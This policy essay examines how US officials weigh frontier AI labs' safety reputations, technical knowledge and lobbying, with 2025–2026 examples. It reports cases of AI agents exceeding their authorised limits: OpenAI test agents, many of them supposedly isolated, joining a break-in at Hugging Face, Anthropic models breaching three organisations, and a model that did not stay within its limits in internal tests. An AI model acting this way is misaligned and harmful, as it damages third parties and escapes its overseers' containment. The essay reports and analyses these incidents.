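In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the commitments covered three duties: making sure products are safe before release, keeping systems secure, and earning the public's trust. They applied to models more powerful than the best that existed at the time, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues took effect.

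Promises like these are weak evidence of a lab's character. A company that has not "earned the public's trust" can always say it is trying, and outsiders usually can't inspect its security. A specific promise, such as not training a model without a certain safeguard, is stronger evidence because people can see when the company breaks it.

The labs' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are supposed to contain promises of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that these documents had become fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Reviewers found nothing connecting a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to a decision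 about releasing the model.

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition of the index, published in July, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades within each area, and then averaged the areas. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the nine. The five American labs did as follows:

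| Lab | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |

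OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means little, since its score is 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The gap between the top three labs and the other two is much larger. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and for the first time it did not return the institute's questionnaire.

Anthropic came first overall in the Future of Life Institute's grading, but its lead was uneven. On existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI, its lead was too small to earn a better grade than OpenAI's, and OpenAI scored slightly higher on risk assessment. Anthropic's lead is clearer in governance and in how much it tells the public. Openness is valuable to officials, but a more open company does not necessarily have safer models. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report,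 and that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

Using the index to explain influence also presents a problem. One of its 37 headings concerns whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and some concern the company's position on AI safety laws. A lab that supports regulation can therefore earn a better safety grade. If officials who favour regulation then listen to that lab, a researcher might credit the lab's safety reputation when the officials simply agreed with its policies. To separate the two, the researcher would have to remove the policy headings from the score.

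The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the index's grades to create "reputational pressure" on companies. That is a reasonable aim, but an official who distrusts AI safety campaigners may not care about a grade from their allies. One of the seven experts heads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Mistral, the French company that came last, told the news agency AFP that the method did not suit developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Officials who favour open models might agree.

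### The pledges to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped an unusually demanding promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous limits. Reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost". The institute advised Anthropic to reverse its change and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding".

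How much the rewrite should reduce an official's trust in Anthropic depends on what a sincere lab would have done. A defender could argue that if one careful company stops while its competitors continue, the world gets the same dangerous models from less careful companies. Suppose an official's trust in the lab's sincerity is 0.8. Suppose also that a sincere lab would drop the pledge under competitive pressure half the time and a self-interested one 90% of the time. The official's trust should then fall to 0.69. If a sincere lab would drop it only 10% of the time, trust should fall to 0.31. (These numbers are invented.)

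But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, so if competition is a good reason to drop it, as the defender argues, the pledge was never worth as much as it seemed. Officials should then be more cautious about the company's other promises, including those that would become hard to keep only later.

Anthropic's reputation may have suffered less relative to its rivals. Four labs retreated at about the same time, and the experts still ranked Anthropic first, so an official deciding which lab to believe had little reason to rank them differently. The retreats did more damage to many companies' advice that government can rely on voluntary measures while the science matures. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) drew a similar conclusion, that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had set up a lasting alternative.

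Some of the same companies have since spoken in favour of slowing down. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option of a pause, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. But each statement is conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms everyone can verify. None of the companies offered to go first, or said what would trigger a pause or end it. Such a statement commits a company to almost nothing until the others agree, so it does little to replace the pledges they withdrew.

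### Break-ins, pauses and shelved models

The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect that summer's security incidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

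Anthropic had similar trouble. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed another incident in September.

These events are evidence about competence as much as sincerity, because a lab that is willing to make sacrifices to reduce risk can still misconfigure a test. An official should doubt the lab's sincerity more only to the extent that it skimped on precautions it knew it needed. The practical damage may be greater than this suggests, because a lab that cannot contain its own tests is a less convincing adviser on how to make testing safe. How the public learned of an incident also matters. Anthropic reported its own breaches, whereas the victim was the first to report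 OpenAI's.

Both companies then delayed some of their own work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

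A pause after a break-in is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because a self-interested lab would probably pause too, since another attack could bring lawsuits and investigations. The shelved release gives an official somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up possible sales. But self-interest could also explain this decision, since businesses don't want to buy a model that exceeds its instructions, and a release that went wrong so soon after the July attack would have been especially embarrassing.

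Restraint before an incident is more informative. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model could expose weaknesses in software, according to NDTV. This limited the company's sales, though the announcement also advertised how powerful the model was. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

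Despite that sacrifice, the safety experts who reviewed Anthropic for the index criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school that killed many civilians. When asked about the company's possible role in such a strike, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

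The contract case also differs from those in the boycott studies, where companies lost government business because people thought they had behaved badly. Anthropic lost it by insisting on limits it regarded as responsible. Whether a sacrifice improves a lab's standing therefore depends on whether the officials concerned think it was worth making.

### What officials themselves think

A survey of how much members of Congress, their staff and agency officials trust each lab would be the most direct evidence, but none appears to be public. The seven experts behind the index are academics and advocates, so their grades reflect the views of people who follow AI safety closely. A congressional aide who handles AI along with several other subjects may never have seen those grades.

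Records of hearings could fill part of the gap, but they would be hard to interpret. McDonnell and Werner compared 203 boycotted companies with 203 matched ones, whereas there are only five American frontier labs, and two of them disclosed break-ins within weeks of each other. An incident might also bring a lab more invitations, because a committee wants an explanation. A useful survey would therefore ask about trust separately from access. It would ask officials whether they believe a lab's account of the facts, whether they believe its stated motives, and whether what it told them has ever changed their minds about a policy.

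## Technical knowledge that officials cannot get elsewhere

Trust in a lab matters most when officials have nobody else to ask. A lab tests a new model before anyone outside the company can use it, so for a time only the lab knows what the model can do. Officials who must make a decision during that time depend on the lab's report. They give the report more or less weight according to the lab's technical credibility, meaning their belief that the lab knows the facts about AI systems and reports them correctly.

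A company can have technical credibility without a reputation for safety, or the reverse. An official might consider a company reckless and still believe its engineers when they explain how a model works, while another might admire a company's caution but suspect that its staff overestimate the danger.

### What a head start is worth

A lab's head start in understanding its model ends when it puts the model on sale, because researchers and competitors can then run their own tests. It can end earlier if a rival builds a similar model and describes it differently, or if a government tests models itself. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both do such testing. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and tests models under agreements with labs.

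Officials can also ask labs for their test results. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department was to collect the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. Hendrix points out in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) that rescinding it discarded tools for spotting the kinds of risk that alarmed the administration a year later.

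A lab's report can carry much more weight when officials are unlikely to learn the same thing elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose a new model can break into hospital computers, and officials who knew this would have a 60% chance of ordering safeguards. Without the lab's report, they have a 10% chance of finding out in time, so the chance of safeguards is 6%. If the lab tells them and they believe it, the chance rises to 60%. The report's weight is that increase, 54 percentage points. If the government had its own testers, who would find the problem 80% of the time, the chance of safeguards without the report would be 48%, and the report's weight would fall to 12 points.

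A lab learns facts about its model before officials do, but it has much less of an advantage in deciding how to respond to them. A lab may be the only organisation that knows its model can find flaws in banking software, but a bank regulator probably knows more about how banks would cope. In practice, lab staff can easily go from explaining a danger to recommending a response, since they are often still in the meeting when someone asks for a solution.

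A lab can also mislead officials by withholding information, even if everything it tells them is true. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind them. Officials who know that a lab ran a test can take its silence about the result as a sign that the result was bad, but they usually don't know which tests a lab ran.

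Casper and colleagues argue that this makes it risky to demand strong evidence of harm before regulating AI, because the companies facing regulation control much of the evidence. They would start with rules that uncover evidence. They also complain that officials may not know whose evidence they are reading. A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors and did not list the company ties of five of them, including one who was a vice president at Meta.

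Their examples mostly concern companies that play down risks. But a lab that wants regulation or publicity could just as well choose to publish its most alarming results. Either way, officials would see a true but unrepresentative sample of what the lab knows.

### Who supplies evidence to regulators

Companies could use their knowledge to dominate the written record. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls one version of this "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. If this were happening, companies' comments to agencies should cite many technical sources. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it by extracting the sources cited in each comment in their collection from federal AI dockets.

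A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while civil society and university comments of the same length cited more than nine. The table gives the ratios, along with the share of preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed) among the research articles each group cited from its own members.

| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business | Preprints among citations to own research |
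|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 64% (75 of 117) |
| Civil society | 2.3 | about 3.4 | 49% (87 of 179) |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 | 39% (178 of 462) |
| Government body | 2.2 | about 5.6 | 19% (5 of 27) |
| Trade association | 1.7 | no clear difference | 29% (2 of 7) |

Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They read the business comments as relying more on a company's status and experience than on outside evidence. Officials can look up a cited source, but they have to trust the company when it offers no support for a statement. Businesses that cite less therefore need more credibility to be equally persuasive.

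The business category, with 709 comments, mixes frontier labs with other companies. Labs also publish many of their findings about models on their own websites, where the method for detecting self-citation worked less well than it did for research articles. A lab with worrying results from an unreleased model might well brief officials privately instead of waiting for an agency to invite comments.

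The 64% figure is also tentative, because it comes from an exploratory comparison of only 117 citations. Preprints aren't necessarily poor research, and they made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited. Once Tran and colleagues allowed for comment length and differences between organisations, businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite preprints. AI also changes so quickly that waiting for peer review could leave officials reading about obsolete models. But when a company cites its own unreviewed research, officials can't rely on either an independent author or a peer reviewer.

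Self-citation was common in every sector, and it depended more on the organisation than on the sector. Thirty-eight organisations, including ten businesses and thirteen civil society groups, accounted for 55% of it. An agency that wants independent evidence should therefore check where each commenter's sources come from, even if the commenter has no product to sell.

### What officials pay attention to

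Regulators say they want technical information. Tran and colleagues report that Topazian, McGinty and Hearne (2024) surveyed 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators and found that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Similarly, *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health* advises scientists who want to influence chemical regulation to favor substance over volume and to help regulators find information that is hard to obtain.

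Chemical regulators are also selective about evidence. The same guide describes a review of one industrial chemical that began with 1,184 papers and kept only the 19 that were judged good and relevant enough. Reviewers often reject studies that do not report routine precautions, such as assigning samples to groups at random. It would be hard for a lab's account of an unreleased model to meet standards like these, because outsiders cannot repeat the tests without access to the model.

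Regulators' survey answers may make them look slightly better than they are, because an official would rather say that good data changed a rule than that a well-connected company did. Evidence of what officials actually do is therefore useful, even if it comes from a different kind of official.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment in which the researchers worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and a control group received only background about the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

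Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the control group had responded, the other groups would have reached 12.8% and 13.4%. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition. LSE's summary of the study, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that this was true regardless of party.

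Legislators in states with less experience of AI engaged more with both kinds of message. This may be because officials most welcome outside knowledge where they have little of their own, though other differences between states could also explain it. Legislatures with more professional resources also engaged more, so officials may need enough staff to use what they receive.

The results are limited because clicking on a link takes far less commitment than voting for a bill, and because the sender was a think tank rather than a company with products to protect. The Living Library dates the experiment to late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators have since heard much more about AI, so a similar email might get less attention today.

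Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), cited by Tran and colleagues, found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties draw on largely different scientific literature. Only 5% of the papers they cited were cited by both sides. Even good data from a lab may therefore carry less weight with officials whose allies don't already use the lab as a source.

The experiment suggests that a lab could get an official's attention as effectively with a vivid example as with a technical report. A lab whose model can break into real software can offer both.

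### Mythos and the review order

The US government was one of the few partners that got Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026), an opinion piece in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes Anthropic's claims that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

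Claims about hacking are easier to check than most claims about AI risk. If a model finds a flaw in a program, the program's makers can see whether the flaw is real. Establishing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is much harder, since nobody can run the full experiment. Officials with access to Mythos could check some of Anthropic's claims themselves, although Anthropic had decided who got access.

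By June many allied governments were relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Hendrix. This is better evidence of the model's usefulness than Anthropic's own description.

The White House had shown little interest in restraining AI. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that July Trump warned against holding AI back with "foolish rules". But in May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the administration was considering an executive order to create a formal government review of new models before release. According to Alberto, officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan.

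Trump postponed signing it in late May because he "didn't like certain aspects". Alberto thinks Trump did not want people to call him a regulator. On 2 June the administration published a version with voluntary review, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".

Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, runs classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government 30 days of access before public release and can become "trusted partners".

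Alberto argues that the change from formal to voluntary made little practical difference, because a lab that refused would look as if it had something to hide. Large customers and investors might also treat it as second-class. This pressure could work well on companies that sell to the government or to cautious businesses. It would work less well on a lab that has a dangerous model and doesn't need official approval, which is the lab officials would most want to test.

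A formal review would also have given officials a more dependable source of technical knowledge of their own. A lab can withdraw from a voluntary review when the results become awkward, so officials still partly depend on the lab's goodwill. Hendrix reports that Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat wrote in Just Security, a national security publication, that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because it was not binding.

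Anthropic wanted more than this. Amodei's essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", published on 10 June, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The administration had accepted the idea of testing before release, but it had refused to make it mandatory and had put an intelligence agency in charge.

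### What explains the turn

Alberto considers Mythos the main cause of the White House's change of position. He also mentions Sacks's departure from the White House and growing public concern, both of which the *New York Times* had reported as factors. Anthropic's advice is a fourth possible cause. The dates and the content of the order help to distinguish between these causes.

Mythos fits both. The plan became public about a month after Anthropic announced the model, and officials justified it mainly on cybersecurity grounds, the area where Mythos had caused alarm. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Hendrix, also thought that the order was a response to new cyber risks from tools like Mythos and that the administration still wanted to avoid heavy regulation.

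But Alberto points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar hacking abilities, and that OpenAI had released it normally without any known security problems. Officials may have reacted partly to the publicity that came with Anthropic's restrictions. Or GPT-5.5 may have made a general rule seem more urgent by showing that the ability was spreading. In either case, officials might have faced the same question soon afterwards without Mythos, and Anthropic's main contribution may have been to make them face it earlier.

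Anthropic's advice explains less of the administration's sudden change. The company had argued for government oversight for years, including the year in which the administration was moving the other way, so its advice cannot by itself explain the shift. The advice may have helped shape the order once officials wanted one. Alberto says the framework looks like a general version of what Anthropic already did. But OpenAI and Google had also been briefed, and testing before release was already familiar from CAISI's agreements with labs, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Anthropic designed the framework.

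Officials could also evidently believe Anthropic's warnings of danger without accepting its remedy. In a May paper on competition with China, Anthropic called Mythos a "wake-up call" and used it to argue for tighter export controls, laws against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and faster government adoption of American AI. Yet in June, Hendrix reports, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, pointed to the administration's willingness to loosen export controls on advanced chips for China.

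Sacks had strongly opposed regulation, so his departure could explain why a plan for formal review got as far as it did, but not why anyone wrote the plan. He also wasn't the only obstacle, because Trump refused to sign the formal version after Sacks had left.

Public opinion explains even less of the order's content. Alberto cites Pew Research Center polling showing that people in both parties worried about AI's effects on jobs, privacy and mental health. An order aimed at those worries would look quite different from one that has the NSA run classified cybersecurity tests. Public concern may have made it politically safer for the White House to act on AI, but it tends to change slowly, so it is a poor explanation for a reversal in a particular month.

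The most plausible account combines Mythos with Sacks's departure, though this makes it impossible to give each a fixed share of the credit. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a review order was 2% with neither event, 10% with Mythos alone, 5% with Sacks's departure alone, and 50% with both. Mythos would then add eight percentage points if Sacks stayed and 45 if he left, so the same evidence from the same lab can matter far more after an opponent leaves.

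The order was softened in late May because Trump disliked parts of the proposal. None of these explanations accounts for that change, since Mythos was no less capable than before, Sacks had not returned, and there is no sign that the public had stopped worrying. Technical evidence could get Trump to consider review, but not to accept a version he thought went too far.

### The June directive

Ten days after the order, the government took a much more drastic step against Anthropic. The company announced on 12 June that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

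According to Hendrix, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had set off the directive by raising concerns with the White House. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the safeguards that stop it from helping with harmful requests.

If the report about Jassy is right, Anthropic was no longer the only company telling officials about Anthropic's models. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so an alarm about them could cost Amazon money, which makes its warning more believable. But Amazon also builds competing models, so officials would need to consider whether it might gain from Anthropic's difficulties.

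In its rebuttal, Anthropic said the risks were no different from those of other models already on the market. It also disputed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Its case did not depend on denying that a jailbreak existed.

Government scientists could test the claim about other models by trying to get the same dangerous help from several companies' models and comparing the answers. If the others were equally easy to misuse, removing only Anthropic's model would do little for security. If Fable 5 gave noticeably better help, Anthropic's argument would fail even though jailbreaks are common.

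Whether a recall is proportionate depends partly on how much risk the government should accept. Anthropic knew more than officials did about how its safeguards worked, but not necessarily about what level of risk was acceptable. It also had an interest in getting its products back on sale.

Anthropic had also made officials somewhat harder to reassure when, two days before the directive, Amodei called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat that frontier models posed to national security. Officials had more reason to believe the company's warnings than its reassurances, because only the warnings went against its commercial interest. Anthropic's reputation for taking danger seriously could therefore have made them quicker to act against it and slower to accept its rebuttal.

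Some critics thought the company had brought this on itself. Hendrix quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, who blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but also called the directive a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

The directive's form gives reason to doubt that technical evidence alone determined it. Americans can use a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can, so a ban based on nationality was a poor match for the problem. Officials may have chosen it because export controls were the fastest legal tool available. The ban also cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to secure their systems. Ball called the move "baffling", given the administration's more relaxed attitude to selling advanced chips to China.

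### Lifting the controls

Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, led the negotiations with US officials over the summer and got the controls lifted, according to NDTV Profit. In early September he spoke alongside the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at a G20 technology meeting, where he praised Trump's support for data centres. Lutnick told Bloomberg Television that Anthropic had "gotten religion" and repaired its relationship with the government. The Pentagon, which had a separate dispute with the company, later said its blacklisting of Anthropic remained in place.

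The lifting of the controls does not prove that Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. Officials might have accepted its argument, but they might also have acted because the company strengthened its safeguards, because they thought the ban was doing too much damage, or because they found Brown easier to deal with. Lutnick's remark fits a repaired relationship better than a settled technical dispute, because he was describing the company's attitude rather than the safety of its models. But a phrase from a television interview is weak evidence of what happened in the negotiations.

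A comparison with other labs would better show whether officials were persuaded by Anthropic's technical case or by its relationship with the administration. If they accepted the technical case, they should not restrict another company's model over a similar jailbreak unless that jailbreak posed a new danger. Harsher treatment of a company on worse terms with the administration, for the same weakness, might suggest that the relationship was decisive.

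Anthropic kept its access to officials even when its policy advice was unwelcome. On 12 September Amodei published another essay calling for regulation and for slowing the development of the most advanced systems. Trump dismissed fears about AI risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. NDTV Profit reports that three days after the essay, Brown discussed those risks by video with Lutnick and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael's willingness to listen did not mean he shared the company's fears, since he had already publicly rejected a former Anthropic researcher's claim that AI could kill everyone.

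On the day of that conversation, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Such talks may help the labs catch each other's mistakes, but they also make it harder for officials to check one lab's account against another's, because the accounts are no longer independent.

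## Whether advice fits what officials already want

Policy fit is how closely a recommendation matches what the officials who receive it already want to do. Officials can reject advice from a lab they trust because they want something else, or follow advice from a lab they distrust because they already meant to do what it recommends. Policy fit is the main alternative to reputation as an explanation of which labs get their way, and political scientists have given two different accounts of why it matters.

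### Helping people who already agree

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who are already on their side, which is hard to explain if lobbying is persuasion or a trade of campaign money for votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, suggested that these legislators are short of time, staff and expertise, and that a lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and political intelligence lets them do more of what they already wanted to do.

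In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator divides a limited amount of effort between issues. A lobbyist's help lets the legislator make more progress on one of them with the same effort, but doesn't change what the legislator wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aide needs ten hours to prepare one workable provision on testing AI models. If a lab does half the preparation for each provision, the aide can prepare two in the same ten hours. An aide who doesn't care about testing won't spend the ten hours, so the lab's offer is of no use to that office.

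If lobbying works by helping officials do what they already want, a safety reputation matters less than if it works by persuasion. Officials still have to trust that the lab's work is competent and contains no hidden favours, but they don't need the lab to convince them that the goal is worthwhile.

Dean Ball's experience as the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan suggests that something similar happens in the executive branch. He told Statecraft in *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that many of the public comments were very helpful, but a small number were far more useful than the rest. His example was specific advice about power for data centres, which helped him get up to speed. The administration already wanted more data centres, so the advice helped officials reach a goal they had chosen.

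Ball's office had perhaps 25 or 30 staff when he left. On his last day, he said on the *Scaling Laws* podcast that he sometimes had 20 minutes or an hour to think through a complicated question (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). Someone that busy will value a recommendation that is ready to use.

But Ball also told Statecraft that he had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined the White House. By late April 2025, about six weeks after the deadline for comments, he had a draft roughly 75% similar to the final version. That left little time for the comments to change the plan's direction, although they could still supply details.

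### The advantage of leaving things alone

The second account starts from how rarely policy changes. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues picked lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, weighted towards those that attract the most lobbying. They interviewed more than 300 people involved and followed the issues through two Congresses, from 1999 to 2002.

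After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues. Where it did change, the change was usually substantial, and the difference in resources between the two sides did little to predict which would win. A bill has to get past committees, both houses and the president, while its opponents need to stop it only once. People who have already organised their lives or businesses around existing policy also tend to defend it.

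So a lab that asks officials to keep an existing policy has an advantage over a lab that asks for a new one, even if officials trust both equally. The 60% figure is not a reliable forecast for AI, where events have moved much faster than in most fields, but new AI policy faces the same obstacles in Congress.

The Action Plan was much easier to influence than a statute. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, called the plan's goals nonbinding, and Ball told Statecraft that the plan was a "should" document without any "shalls". Agencies had to agree to the items that concerned them, but the plan didn't need a Senate majority. If fit matters, labs should have done well in the plan on requests that officials liked, and worse on requests that also needed Congress.

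### The March 2025 requests

The plan began with an executive order of 23 January 2025, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. The request for information was open for comment from 6 February to 15 March. In April the White House (2025) published the more than 10,000 comments it had received, and the plan came out on 23 July.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the 10,068 comments closely and used a language model to classify the rest. They found that technology companies broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation. The companies largely did not advocate for safety in their comments, with Anthropic the notable exception.

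The table shows some of the labs' requests beside the text of the plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains an unofficial copy of the plan. Anthropic's requests come from its 6 March letter (Anthropic, 2025), and the other companies' requests come from Dinesh's summary of their letters.

| Request | Who asked | Result in the July plan | Already administration policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
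| Government testing of models for national security risks | Anthropic, Amazon | Included, in partnership with the labs and without any duty to take part | Partly: the testing body and its agreements with labs already existed, but its future was uncertain |
| Support for open models | Meta | Included, though developers still decide whether to release a model openly | The plan mentions no earlier step, but the request suited the goal of American leadership |
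| A nationwide water permit for data centres | Meta | Agencies are to "explore the need" for one | Faster permitting was; this particular permit is unclear |
| Exclusions from environmental review | OpenAI | Included | Yes, in outline |
| A federal override of state AI laws | Amazon, Google, OpenAI | Not included; agencies may limit some funding to states with burdensome rules | Hostility to strict AI rules was; an override was not |
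| Tighter chip export controls, including on Nvidia's H20 | Anthropic | Stronger enforcement and new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment, but nothing on the H20 | Partly: controls dated from Trump's first term |
| Looser export rules, in different forms | Google, OpenAI, Meta | Not included | Partly: officials had announced the end of one disputed rule |

Environmental review is the clearest case of a lab asking for what officials were already doing. A categorical exclusion exempts a type of project from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act because such projects normally do little harm. OpenAI asked for exclusions, and the plan includes them for data centres. But *Data Centers and Permitting Reform* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the plan's exclusions as consistent with existing directives, and the plan itself says Trump had already reformed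 the review rules at almost every relevant agency. The think tank IFP (2025) had also asked officials to identify exclusions that agencies could adopt. OpenAI's request probably made very little difference.

The administration was less certain to support model testing. Anthropic had asked it to preserve the AI Safety Institute, develop national security tests, obtain classified computing facilities for those tests, and hire people who understood both AI and security. The plan includes something close to each request. Under it, the institute, which officials had by then renamed CAISI, would evaluate models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", a phrase also used in Anthropic's letter.

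Anthropic may well have mattered more on testing than OpenAI did on exclusions, because the administration's hostility to talk of AI safety had put the institute's survival in doubt. Anthropic also had the easier job, since it was defending something that already existed. But Amazon wanted federal support for the science of evaluating models too, and TechTarget reported that a think tank had asked the government to preserve and refocus the institute. Officials also left out the proposal in Anthropic's letter to require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed such risks.

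The plan matches many of Anthropic's requests that have little to do with safety. Anthropic wanted federal employees to use AI much more widely, and the plan directs agencies to give staff access to language models wherever their work could benefit. The plan also supports building power generation and data centres on federal land, as Anthropic asked. But Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys, and the plan directs statisticians to use data they already collect. The plan also omits Anthropic's proposed target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and its suggestion that officials examine how AI might change the tax base.

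A simple count of the requests included in the plan would therefore give Anthropic a respectable score, but almost any AI company could have made many of those requests. The plan omits the ones that set Anthropic apart, such as a ban on H20 sales and eventual compulsory testing.

The labs also chose and worded their requests with the White House in mind. The letter from OpenAI's Lehane (2025) opens by quoting Trump's executive order. Anthropic's letter begins with support for America's "dominance and leadership", praises the administration's energy policy, and puts model testing under the heading of national security. Anthropic's letter does not mention state AI laws, although the company later opposed the attempt to block them. A high rate of agreement between the letters and the plan may therefore mainly show that the labs correctly guessed what the White House would accept.

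### Can similar wording show influence?

Agreement between the letters and the plan can't by itself support Dinesh's claim that the companies influenced the plan. His best argument is that some matches are too specific to have arisen independently, such as the one with Meta's proposal for a "Nationwide Permit for Data Center Uses."

The argument has some force. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's request had a 20% chance of leading officials to include an item in a plan. If the item is as general as "faster permits", officials might have included it 95% of the time even without the request's influence. Finding it in the plan then raises the probability that the request was responsible from 20% to only 21%. If the item is so specific that officials would otherwise have included it only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 71%.

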